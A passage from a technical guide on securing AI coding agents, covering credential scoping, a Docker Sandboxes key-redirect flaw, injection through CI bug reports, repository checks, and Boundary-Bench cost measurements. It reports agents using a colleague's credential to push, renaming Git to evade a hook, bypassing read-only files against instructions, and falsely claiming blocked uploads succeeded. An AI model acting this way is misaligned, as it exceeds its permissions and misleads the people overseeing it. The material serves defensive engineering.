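| Can read | 30 repositories | the shop's repository |
| Can write to | every branch without extra protection | `fix-cart` |
| Time left if it leaks after 10 minutes | almost 90 days | 50 minutes |
| Work after a leak | check 30 repositories, cancel the token and replace it wherever the developer uses it | check one branch, cancel the token |

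The narrow token would still let a thief copy the shop's code, because a token that can push to a repository can normally read all of it. Code hosts also tend to issue tokens for whole repositories, so enforcing the branch limit usually requires a separate rule on the server or a Git proxy like the one in the cloud version of Claude Code.

According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in 300 public container images. In the first round of 100 images, bots first used the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds and had used all of them within 15 minutes. A key that lasts an hour therefore gives a prepared thief plenty of time to use it.

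Abuse of the OpenAI keys came more slowly. Bots tested them briefly and then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image appeared, one key received 143 requests in less than a day, which consumed over 18 million input tokens (the units of text the provider charges for) and emptied the account. A key that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. Some OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model.

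Giving credentials a short lifetime therefore helps mostly against delayed misuse, while narrow permissions also help in the first minute after a leak. The decoys were in public registries that bots search constantly, so attackers may take longer to find a key that an agent leaks somewhere less visible.

A token can be long-lived even if it is fetched often. Docker's example runs `gh auth token` on the laptop and by default keeps the result for 55 minutes before running it again. But the command prints the developer's existing GitHub token, so each refresh will usually return the same token, with its broad rights. The helper provides the benefit in the table only if it requests a new, narrower token for each task.

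### The Docker Sandboxes flaw of November 2026

Injection relies on the destination check, and in Docker Sandboxes that check was incomplete. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, involved third-party kits. A kit is a configuration file that tells Docker how to set up an agent, and Docker lets it specify which domains receive which credential. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the problem and described it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. An attack would have gone like this:

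1. The developer runs a kit and approves its use of their Anthropic key at `api.anthropic.com`. Docker records the service and the domain.
2. The kit's publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, releases an update that names a different server as the key's destination.
3. At the next run, Docker finds an approval for the Anthropic service but doesn't compare the new domain with the recorded one.
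4. The proxy adds the real key to a request and sends it to the attacker's server, without another prompt.

The microVM worked as intended, and the failure didn't require escaping it. The proxy, which is trusted with every key, sent this one to the wrong place. In Anderson's terms, Docker had a correct list of authorised uses, but the monitor didn't check all of it. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* had described the right behaviour, which was to require a new approval whenever a kit requests domains that the existing approval doesn't cover.

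A kit can also declare which hosts its sandbox may reach, so one update could redirect the key and request the network access needed to send it. A domain allowlist that the kit can't extend might have stopped the request.

The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, from version 0.43.0 of Docker Sandboxes until Docker released 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The new version sends credentials only to approved destinations. PCQuest reports that Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test credential and that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

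Developers can't tell from past logs whether their keys were stolen. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the logs didn't record when the proxy added a key to a request, so a theft would look like ordinary permitted traffic. Developers who ran a third-party kit on an affected version should check whether the kit's destinations changed, and replace the keys if they did or if they can't tell.

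An approval should cover a particular configuration, not just the name of a kit or service. The harness can store a hash of the configuration with the approval and require a new approval if the hash changes. As Faisal reports in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026), Endor Labs advises reviewing kits that developers run repeatedly from the same tag, branch or folder, because the contents can change while the reference stays the same.

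It would be better to ask for approval again only when an update changes the credentials, their destinations, the permitted hosts or the commands that run, because asking after every update would soon produce the approval fatigue described earlier. The request should show the old and new values together, since a developer is more likely to notice that a key will now go to an unfamiliar server in a short comparison than in a complete configuration file.

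### CI jobs that read outsiders' text

Suppose the web shop's code is public and the team adds a CI job where an agent reads and labels each new bug report. Anyone can file a report that contains injected instructions. If the job also has the key used to deploy the shop, it may meet all three conditions for a leak described earlier, since the agent could send the key out by posting a public comment. No developer watches the job, so nobody will reject a strange command.

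Pull requests from strangers are even riskier because the job may run the code they contain. For example, a changed test can read the job's environment variables directly.

Such jobs should therefore hold no secret whose loss would matter. The team can divide the work in two:

- The job that runs the agent gets the bug report and, at most, a token for reading the public repository. It produces a label.
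- A separate job has permission to change labels. It runs no model, and accepts only labels from a fixed list.

If the agent's job only chooses a label and a separate job holds the deployment key, an attacker who controls the agent can choose the wrong label but can't obtain the key. The same separation works for code if the agent's job produces a patch and a person reviews it before any job with valuable secrets runs it.

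The two jobs also need separate, clean machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes malicious Python packages that installed a startup hook, which stayed in place even after the package was uninstalled. The security company Island warned that the hook could reach later CI jobs that used the same Python installation and had access to cloud secrets. The latest version delivered only a harmless placeholder, but an earlier one had installed a remote access tool.

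Defaults for unattended runs vary. If no one has approved a third-party kit's use of a credential, Docker starts the sandbox without that credential, so a forgotten approval can break the job but doesn't expose the credential. GitLab reads its agent sandbox settings only from the default branch, so a stranger's merge request can't loosen the network rules unless someone merges it. But if the sandbox can't start, GitLab by default runs the agent without it and prints a warning in the job's log. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make the job fail instead, though GitLab can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own container image or setup script.

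## Keeping unwanted changes out of the repository

At the end of a session, the agent submits changes that colleagues will download and build servers will run. Comparing the changed file paths with the task can reveal stray files and edits elsewhere in the project, but catching a harmful edit in a permitted file requires tests and a reviewer. An agent can skip most checks that run on the developer's machine, so the code host should enforce the rules that must hold.

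### Five kinds of repository pollution

| Kind | Example in the web shop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stray files | a debugging script in the project's root | clutter, and sometimes a leaked secret |
| Edits outside the task | a rewritten checkout page | more to review, and new bugs |
| Committed secrets | the payment key in a script | everyone with a copy of the repository has the key |
| Destructive Git operations | a force push over a colleague's commits | lost work |
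| Configuration that other tools execute | an editor task that starts a command | code runs later, outside the sandbox |

Some of the available rates come from real commits and others from tests designed to provoke mistakes, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of mistake is most common.

### Stray files and unnecessary edits

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches that eighteen models had written in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers undid one block of changed lines at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

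On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded. Few of these were debugging leftovers. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing a bug, and scratch scripts almost never ended up in the final patch. The study covers only successful patches, and an agent that fails or stops halfway may leave more behind. No one seems to have measured stray files in everyday repositories.

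Most of the unneeded code came from writing the fix itself. Of the blocks the researchers probed, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by raising an error on an input the tests didn't cover, so a reviewer can't dismiss them as clutter. By the same test, about 14% of the code blocks in the human developers' patches were unneeded. A second measure, which also gave credit for matching the developers' behaviour, favoured the developers, so the study doesn't settle who over-edits more.

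Patch size is a poor measure of unwanted changes. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but 61% of the agents' extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, and a team may want many of those edits.

Agents are more likely to make needless edits when the request implies a fault that doesn't exist. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents were told to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Without an external checker, Haiku 4.5 edited the code needlessly in 64% of runs, Fable 5.1 in 80% and Sonnet 5.5 in 100%. In its other five runs, Fable removed the feature altogether. When the agents also had a checker, which found nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are a small sample, but it takes little effort to run a check first and call the agent only if the check finds something.

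In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had gone beyond the stated scope in 10.2% of those episodes, which don't include cases where a developer undid an edit without objecting.

### Secrets, Git operations and configuration

GitGuardian (2026), which sells secret scanning, found secrets in about 3.2% of the public commits that Claude Code helped write in 2025. The rate for all public commits was 1.5%, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). This doesn't prove that the agent caused the difference. GitGuardian points out that less experienced developers may ignore an agent's warnings or tell it to include a key. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026)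 notes a lack of benchmarks for leaks under realistic development conditions. Such benchmarks could help separate the agent's mistakes from the user's.

MCP server configuration files are a common place for such keys, partly because the servers' documentation often recommends putting them there. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in these files, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports that 2,117 of them were valid.

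For Git operations and configuration, the best figures come from the trap scenarios by Qu and colleagues described earlier. Their list of Git actions includes force pushes, hard resets (which discard uncommitted work), branch deletions and commits that skip the project's hooks. One run of the benchmark gave these rates of overstepping:

| Agent | Git scenarios | Configuration scenarios |
|---|---|---|
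| OpenHands | 1.7% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 3.3% | 45.0% |
| Codex CLI | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Each agent and model was tested on only 30 Git scenarios and 20 configuration scenarios, and the models are now old. The figures also don't measure how many of the configuration changes would have made another program run something, and there seems to be no published rate for that.

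An agent can also push changes using someone else's credential. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked the agent to push its work. The agent's own credential failed, but a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions.

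### Comparing the diff with the task

Scope is hard to enforce while the agent works, because the developer may not know in advance which files the fix needs. It is easier to check at the end, when Git's diff lists every changed file.

Suppose the cart task allows changes to anything under `src/cart/` and `tests/cart/`, and the agent has committed its work to a branch. The check has three steps.

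**List the changed paths.** This command compares the branch with the point where it left `main`:

```text
git diff --no-renames --name-status main...HEAD

A  .vscode/tasks.json
A  debug-cart.js
M  package-lock.json
M  src/cart/currency.js
M  src/cart/discount.js
M  src/cart/total.js
M  src/cart/total.snap
M  tests/cart/discount.test.js
M  tests/cart/total.test.js
```

`A` marks an added file and `M` a modified one. With `--no-renames`, Git lists a moved file under both its old and its new path. Without this option, a check that reads only the new path would accept a file that the agent had moved from `src/payment/` to `src/cart/`.

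**Compare them with the permitted patterns.** Six of the nine files match. The first three don't.

**Ask a person about the remainder.** The developer might decide as follows:

| File | What the developer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `package-lock.json` | a newer version of the rounding library, which fixes the bug | accept |
| `debug-cart.js` | a leftover script containing the payment key | leave out, and replace the key if it has left the laptop |
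| `.vscode/tasks.json` | a command that the editor can start when it opens the project | leave out |

The developer has to make only three scope decisions, each about a specific file. These are much easier than deciding whether to approve a shell command halfway through the task.

The developer must store the check's patterns where the agent can't edit them, such as outside its branch, or the agent could widen its own scope. The command covers only committed changes, so the developer should also run `git status` to find uncommitted ones. The overall diff omits a file that the agent added in one commit and deleted in the next, so the check should list the paths in each commit as well.

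### What a path check gets wrong

Any of the six permitted files could still contain harmful changes. The agent could make the failing test pass by changing the expected total in `total.snap` or by deleting the assertion that fails. It could also fix the total but introduce a security flaw in the same file. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests by agents and found recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal, in which a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder. A path check would allow any of these weaknesses in `discount.js`.

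Narrower patterns would help only partly. More than half of the code blocks that Goel and colleagues marked as unneeded were in functions that the human developers had also changed, so even a check that allowed changes only to listed functions would have passed them.

The opposite error is to flag a change that the task needs, such as the lockfile change above. `package-lock.json` records the exact version of every package, so upgrading one library also changes this file, which is outside the cart directory. A task may also need changes to build settings. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that of 214 agent pull requests that needed revision, 30 had their build configuration changed during review. In those cases, the agent had probably changed too few files.

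The check should therefore send unmatched files to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. If the same harmless file comes up every week, the team can write a rule for it, such as accepting a lockfile change when only the named package has a new version. Permitting all lockfile changes would be a mistake because a changed lockfile can bring in a malicious package.

### A separate copy as a staging area

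Leaving out the two unwanted files is easier if the agent never works in the developer's own directory. A worktree would give the agent a separate directory, but it shares the developer's branches. A disposable clone has its own branches and history, and a hard reset there doesn't affect the developer's uncommitted work.

When the agent has finished, the developer can fetch its branch and copy only the accepted files to a new one:

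```sh
git fetch ../shop-agent fix-cart
git switch -c fix-cart-reviewed main
git restore --source=FETCH_HEAD --staged --worktree -- \
  src/cart tests/cart package-lock.json
git commit -m "Fix cart total"
```

The new branch has a single commit with seven files. It doesn't include the script, the editor task or the agent's intermediate commits. If `main` has changed since the agent started, `git restore` will overwrite any newer work in those directories.

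Fetching copies commits but not the clone's hooks, settings or uncommitted files. The developer should avoid running other Git commands inside the clone, because the agent may have changed a setting there that makes Git start a program.

A separate copy of the repository protects only local work. An agent with permission to push can damage the remote repository from any directory, so it still needs credentials with limited permissions.

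### Hooks and secret scanners on the laptop

Git can run a program before it records a commit (a pre-commit hook) and before it sends commits to a server (a pre-push hook). If the program reports a failure, Git cancels the commit or push. The web shop's team could use the pre-commit hook to search for secrets and the pre-push hook to check the changed paths.

A secret scanner searches for text that matches the known format of an API key or token, and often for long, random-looking strings. Some scanners also contact the provider to check whether a key still works. GitGuardian reports that about 46% of critical secrets have no such check, so a team that acts only on confirmed keys will miss many important ones.

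Scanners are also less effective in the newer places where agents keep secrets. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that existing detectors look for secrets as quoted values in code, but a skill file may contain a password in an ordinary sentence. A scanner that checks commits will not find a key that a test printed to the screen.

Local hooks catch a mistake before it leaves the laptop, when it is easiest to fix. But Git has a built-in option to skip the hooks, a new clone doesn't include them, and a process with the developer's permissions can edit or delete them. deadpush's hardened mode protects its hooks from editing but doesn't remove Git's option to skip them.

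A harness can block destructive Git commands before they run. Sailthru's *Leash*, a small open-source tool, blocks force pushes, hard resets and forced branch deletions while allowing ordinary commits and pushes. According to its documentation, Leash can't catch commands that bypass the tools it intercepts. Lim and Neo cite a case in which Claude Mythos 5 called Git under another name and so got around a hook that blocked Git. Anthropic found the case by monitoring its internal use of the model.

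### Rules on the code host

The code host can reject a push regardless of what happened on the developer's computer. Its checks run on another machine, so a local process can't turn them off unless it has access to an account with permission to do so.

| Barrier | Where it runs | Can a local process skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worktree or disposable clone | laptop | yes, unless a sandbox confines the agent to it |
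| Pre-commit and pre-push hooks | laptop | yes |
| Secret scanner in a hook | laptop | yes, by skipping the hook |
| Push protection | code host | no, but some accounts can override it |
| Branch protection | code host | no, but an administrator may be exempt |
| Human review | code host | no, if branch protection requires it |

Push protection is a secret scan that the host runs before it accepts new commits. If the agent's branch contains a payment key in a recognisable format, the host rejects the push. By default, anyone with write access on GitHub can override the block by giving a reason, but an organisation can require another person's approval. Teams whose agents push without supervision should require this approval.

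Branch protection sets conditions for changing a branch, such as a pull request, passing tests and a colleague's approval. It can also forbid force pushes and deletion. It doesn't replace push protection, which blocks pushes that contain detected secrets, because teams usually protect only `main`. If an agent pushes a secret key to an unprotected branch such as `fix-cart`, the key is on the server before anyone reviews the pull request.

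The team can also require the path check to pass before a merge. The build server should load the check and its patterns from `main`, because an agent could otherwise edit them on its own branch so that its changes pass.

These rules apply to accounts and can't distinguish a developer from an agent using the developer's token. If that developer is an administrator, the agent may be exempt from the rules or able to change them. The agent should therefore have its own account without administrator rights. Colleagues' credentials also need to be out of its reach, as Lim and Neo's test shows, because an agent with one of them could open a pull request from its own account and approve it from the colleague's.

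Of the barriers here, only a human reviewer can judge whether the new cart total is right. The reviewer should start from the list of changed files, not the agent's summary. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that pull request descriptions sometimes understated the scope or claimed changes that weren't in the code. Only 1.7% of the pull requests were highly inconsistent, but they took 3.5 times as long to merge.

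An agent can reduce the reviewer's work by tidying its patch first, though neither method that Goel and colleagues tested is reliable enough to run unchecked:

| Method | Unneeded code it removed | Share of removals that were correct | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model justifies each block and drops those it can't | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| A program removes each block that the available tests don't need | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

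The second method worked on only 2,495 patches with suitable tests. It removes more than the first, but it also deletes features that no test covers. The first method is the safer default, and the reviewer should see what it removed.

### Files that run after the agent has finished

A sandbox restricts the agent's processes, but not the programs that later open the files those processes wrote. Suppose the agent writes a command to `.vscode/tasks.json` inside the sandbox, which it may do if the project is writable and the file isn't a protected path. When the developer later opens the project in an editor outside the sandbox, the editor reads the file and runs the command with the developer's full access.

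Several everyday tools can execute project files in this way:

- editors, through tasks, extensions and workspace settings
- build tools and package managers, through build files and installation scripts
- Git, through hooks and some of its settings
- build servers, through workflow files, often with deployment keys nearby.

Fadilpašić (July 2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that leading coding agents were vulnerable when a program outside the sandbox read their output.

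Developers should treat everything written in the sandbox as untrusted until someone has reviewed it. Files that only configure tools should be protected paths. NVIDIA also recommends running the whole editor in the sandbox, along with every hook and tool server it starts, so that a file the agent has changed never runs with more access than the agent had. If that isn't practical, the developer should check the diff before opening the project in an editor or running its build.

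Blocking all such files isn't possible, because agents legitimately edit some of them. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) collected 387 pull requests in which agents had changed build files. The code host can require a named owner to approve changes to these files before a merge, and the developer can run the first build in a sandbox without secrets.

Instruction files influence every later agent session, and mistakes in them can last. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories never changed after their first commit. For 13 days after a project at the software company Supabase moved to a new version of the React library, a skill file still had instructions for agents to use patterns from an old version. A team should review an agent's edit to `AGENTS.md` as carefully as an edit to the code.

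### Why deleting a secret leaves it in the history

Suppose the agent commits `debug-cart.js` with the payment key inside, then notices the mistake and deletes the file in a second commit. The key is still in the repository, in the first commit, even though the current version of the project no longer contains it and the overall diff doesn't list the file.

Each Git commit records a snapshot of the whole project and a link to the commit before it. The second commit's snapshot leaves out the script, but the commit links to the first, which still includes the script. Anyone who clones the branch, including attackers who search public repositories, receives both commits and can open the older version with one command.

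What the developer should do depends on whether the commits have left the laptop:

- **Not yet pushed.** The developer can build a clean branch, as in the staging example, and push only that. The old commits stay on the laptop until Git eventually clears them out, but the push doesn't include them.
- **Already pushed.** The developer should revoke the key first, because someone may have copied it. Rewriting the branch's history comes second and may not be complete, since colleagues' clones, forks and the host's own records of pull requests can all keep the old commits.

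Combining the commits into one when merging doesn't solve the problem either. `main` then receives only the final result, but the original commits can remain available through the pull request.

Many teams never revoke the key. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*).

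## Testing the controls and measuring what they cost

A sandbox that appears to be working can have gaps caused by a mistyped path, a missing package or an exception in another settings file. A few short tests before a session can reveal them. Restrictions can also make agents less successful and more expensive, as a strict security policy did for all twelve agents tested in Boundary-Bench, a benchmark from August 2026.

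### Testing the boundary before the agent starts

Boundary-Bench runs existing coding tasks under security restrictions and compares the results with unrestricted runs. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, describe the pre-flight probes that it runs before each agent starts. A probe is a small test of one restriction, and there are three kinds:

- Direct probes attempt a forbidden action, which must fail.
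- Adversarial probes attempt it by a simple detour, such as starting another shell or connecting to a numeric address instead of a hostname. These must fail too.
- Enablement probes attempt permitted work, which must succeed.

If a required probe gives the wrong result, Boundary-Bench discards the environment and sets up a new one, so no agent runs without a restriction that should be there. Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting gives only part of this protection because it doesn't test whether the developer listed the right paths.

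The web shop's developer can run similar checks in a few minutes. Suppose the sandbox has the stricter file settings shown earlier, and `registry.npmjs.org` is the only allowed domain. The developer first creates a decoy file, `~/.ssh/probe.txt`, and confirms in an ordinary terminal that it opens. They then ask the agent to carry out these checks, and decline any offer to retry outside the sandbox:

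| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open the decoy with the file-reading tool | a permission rule refuses |
| Run a short Node script that opens the decoy | the script can't read it |
| `touch ~/sandbox-probe` | an error, and no new file |
| `sh -c 'touch ~/sandbox-probe'` | the same |
| `curl https://example.com` | a refusal, or a prompt to decline |
| `curl --noproxy '*' https://example.com` | a network error |
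| `npm view lodash version` | a version number |
| `npm test -- catalogue` | the tests pass |

The Node script tests the sandbox alone, because Claude Code's file rules don't apply to it. The first `curl` command uses the proxy and checks the list of domains, while the second tries to connect without it and checks that traffic can't leave by another route. According to Anthropic, the proxy returns a 403 error for a forbidden request, whereas a program that doesn't use the proxy gets a network or name-lookup error. The last check uses the catalogue tests because the cart test is already failing.

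Permitted work can fail for reasons that are hard to guess. On Linux, a sandboxed command has its own private `localhost`, so tests can't connect directly to a database running outside the sandbox on the same laptop. Most database drivers also ignore the proxy, so they can't reach even an allowed host. A developer who learns this beforehand can have the tests start their own database inside the sandbox. Otherwise, the agent may waste much of the session on an error it can't fix.

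A refusal is evidence that a control works only if the action would have succeeded without it, so the developer opens the decoy first. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a test in which injected text told the agent to change a protected file. The agent never made the change even without restrictions, so the absence of harmful edits under the sandbox was no evidence that the sandbox worked.

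For unattended runs, a startup script can run the probes inside the agent's container and exit if any result is wrong. The developer should repeat the checks after changing the settings or updating the harness, since several of Claude Code's sandbox rules have changed between versions. The developer can remove the decoy once the tests are finished.

### How Boundary-Bench measures the cost

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs that include compiling programs, repairing Git repositories and configuring servers. Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve pairs of a model and a harness under three policies, each of which adds restrictions to the one before:

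- **Control** gives the agent administrator rights, an open network and a writable filesystem.
- **Non-root** makes the agent run as an ordinary user.
- **NIST-derived high**, the strict policy, also limits the network to 205 domains and makes most of the filesystem read-only. It blocks every route to administrator rights. The name refers to a US catalogue of security controls.

The 205 domains are adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web and include the main code hosts and package registries. The researchers didn't tailor the list to the tasks. Only 9 of the 30 domains used in the benchmark's supplied solutions were on the list, so agents often had to find the same software elsewhere. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, and they saw only ordinary error messages.

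Each pair attempted each task three times under each policy, which makes 12 × 89 × 3 × 3 = 9,612 scored runs. For a pair *m* under a policy *p*, SR is the percentage of runs that passed and C is the average cost per task. The benchmark measures the effect of the policy as

ΔSR = SR(*m*, *p*) − SR(*m*, control)

ΔC = 100 × [C(*m*, *p*) − C(*m*, control)] / C(*m*, control)

ΔSR is the change in success rate in percentage points, and ΔC is the percentage change in cost. For example, xAI's Grok 4.5 passed 82.0% of its runs without restrictions and 74.9% under the strict policy, so ΔSR is −7.1 points. The cost of one pass through all the tasks rose from $46.20 to $123.49, so ΔC is 100 × 77.29 / 46.20 = 167.3%.

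### Losses in success and increases in cost

Under the strict policy, success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 points, and costs rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. These five pairs include the extremes:

| Model and harness | Success: control → strict | Change in points | Cost of 89 tasks: control → strict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | −7.1 | $46.20 → $123.49 | +167.3% |
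| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | −9.7 | $45.59 → $58.88 | +29.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% → 65.2% | −12.3 | $215.26 → $290.11 | +34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | −18.0 | $13.28 → $15.41 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | −18.3 | $113.89 → $138.21 | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5's success rate held up best, but its cost rose by far the most. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose only slightly, but its success rate fell sharply. The total cost divided by the number of tasks solved rose from about $0.63 to $1.85 with Grok 4.5, and from $0.21 to $0.32 with Luna. Luna remained much cheaper per solved task, but it left almost half of the tasks unsolved.

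The harness also affects the result. In the researchers' tests, the strict policy lowered Grok 4.5's success rate by 7.1 points in Grok Build and 13.9 points in Codex. A team can't assume that the same restrictions will affect a model equally in a different harness.

Much of the loss came from taking away administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, average success was 72.5% under the control policy, 66.9% for an ordinary user and 65.1% under the strict policy. A coding agent on a laptop usually runs as an ordinary user already, so adding file and network limits may lower its success rate by less than the headline figures. Some pairs did slightly better under the strict policy than as an ordinary user, but Kimi K3 lost almost six more points.

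### Tasks that the policy made impossible

An agent can fail under a strict policy because the task has become harder or because the policy forbids something the task requires. To separate the two, Davidovich and colleagues looked for at least one solution to each task that worked under the strict policy:

- For 50 tasks, the solution supplied with the benchmark still worked.
- For 32 tasks, it failed, but the researchers wrote another that complied with the policy.
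- For the other 7, no permitted solution exists. Six require writing to a protected location, such as installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh requires a file from a blocked website.

The audit also found five tasks whose automatic checks were too narrow. In one, the agent had to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. Agents did this in their own workspace, but the check looked only in the administrator's search path, so all 36 strict runs failed. With a corrected check, 80.6% of those runs passed. The figures for individual pairs above use the original checks, so they slightly overstate the losses.

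With the corrections, success on the 82 solvable tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the drop came from the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost was 2.59 times as high. On the 50 tasks whose supplied solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance, and the cost was 1.14 times as high.

This suggests a simple test for the web shop. Before giving an agent a strict sandbox, the team can run its usual installation, build and test commands inside it, without a model. If they all work unchanged, the restrictions probably won't hinder the agent much. If one fails, the team can allow the directory or domain it needs, or explain in the project's instructions how to do the job within the restrictions.

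### What agents do after a refusal

Davidovich and colleagues sorted runs on the solvable tasks by how they ended. A run counted as a timeout if it used at least 95% of the time allowed. A failed run counted as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs for its task, and any other failure counted as a wrong solution.

| Policy | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
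| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. In Codex, the additional failures were mostly wrong solutions, while models running in Terminus-2, a general-purpose harness, accounted for most of the extra timeouts. Successful runs under the policy used 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same task without restrictions.

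*Failure as a Process* (2026) found a similar pattern in command-line agents. Failing agents usually kept using computing time after they had lost any chance of success. The paper recommends limiting how long an agent may spend trying to recover.

To find out where the extra cost came from, Davidovich and colleagues ran two of the tasks 100 times per condition with GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex. The policy hardly changed the agent's success rate at compiling CompCert, a C compiler, but success on a task that involved training an image classifier fell from 90% to 29%. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. After reading all 200 restricted runs, the researchers attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds, in which the agent built its tools from source or found substitute data. That figure covers only two tasks and one model in Codex, so it can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

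These workarounds stayed within the policy but can still create work for a reviewer. If the cart task needs a package from a blocked server, an agent might find a copy on an allowed one. The copy could be outdated or malicious, and the network filter would still let it through.

Among the 2,051 strict runs with complete logs, 675 had at least one blocked action. Network blocks were repeated the most. Runs with at least one network block averaged 10.5 of them, while runs with refused privileges averaged 1.4 refusals and runs with refused writes had exactly one. Some of the repeated network blocks were probably caused by package installers automatically retrying failed downloads.

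Clearer error messages may help. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), two small Qwen models tried to fetch data that they weren't allowed to access. When an added layer changed how the error reached them, they made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, they made several requests and reported the problem in only 50% to 67% of runs. In 33% to 50% of runs, they wrote a result file with invented contents. The test used only six tasks per model in each condition, but the remedy is easy to apply. Claude Code already names the blocked host in the command's result, so the agent doesn't have to guess why the connection failed.

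An agent's final answer may also fail to show that a control blocked an action. In Boundary-Bench's task with the blocked website, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset it couldn't download. Thirteen runs still passed by submitting the exact number, perhaps because the model had memorised it. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a control blocked four uploads, and each time the agent claimed the upload had succeeded. The developer should therefore check the harness's record of blocked actions as well as the agent's summary.

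Some agents try to remove the restriction itself. When Lim and Neo made a file read-only, all three models they tested sometimes bypassed the protection, and Kimi K3 kept doing so after `CLAUDE.md` explicitly forbade it.

### Measuring protection as well as cost

These results come from one benchmark, Boundary-Bench, whose tasks involve more system administration than fixing a shopping cart does. With three runs per task, small differences between pairs mean little. The strict policy also changed several restrictions at once, so the effect of the domain list alone can't be determined from the results.

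The benchmark doesn't measure how much security the policy provides. The probes confirm only that the restrictions are active, not that they are the right ones. An agent could leak a key without breaking any rule, because the strict policy lets it read files anywhere on the system and the list of allowed domains includes `gist.github.com`, the text-sharing service to which an agent in an earlier example tried to upload a script.

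Singh and Srinivasa measured, on a much smaller scale, both how well controls prevented harm and how much they interfered with harmless work. They gave a coding agent 18 tasks with injected instructions and 12 harmless ones, running each twice. To detect harm, they planted a fake secret, checked what arrived at two local servers and checked whether protected files had changed. A guard checked proposed tool calls, including their destinations, and a sandbox blocked network access. In some configurations, a mediator outside the sandbox delivered uploads to an approved server.

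| Controls | Attacks that caused harm, of 36 | Harmless tasks completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a check for secret lines | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the observed harm but also made every harmless task that needed an upload fail. The mediator allowed those uploads but also let some leaks through, because it checked where a request was going but not what it contained. The last configuration refused any upload that included a complete line from the secrets file. In two runs of one task, the agent sent the secret without the variable name in front of it, so the check missed it.

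In a follow-up, the mediator accepted only a fixed public message. This stopped both attacks, but it also blocked both harmless uploads because the agent had written the line break in a different form. When the mediator accepted either form, the harmless uploads went through and the attacks still failed. Two attack runs and two harmless runs show that the check can work, but they are too few to estimate its reliability. The check depends on having the exact content of the upload in advance, which is realistic for a status report but not for source code.

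The study used one small model and tasks the researchers had already explored, so its rates won't apply to other agents. Its methods are more widely useful. The researchers judged each control by what reached the server, because a control's own log can be misleading. In another experiment, for example, a guard blocked twelve actions because its judging model had run out of space for an answer, not because it had found them dangerous. Checking the server can also miss a leak. The researchers' first detector overlooked three encoded copies of the secret, which they found later by decoding the uploads.

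### Six actions in the web shop

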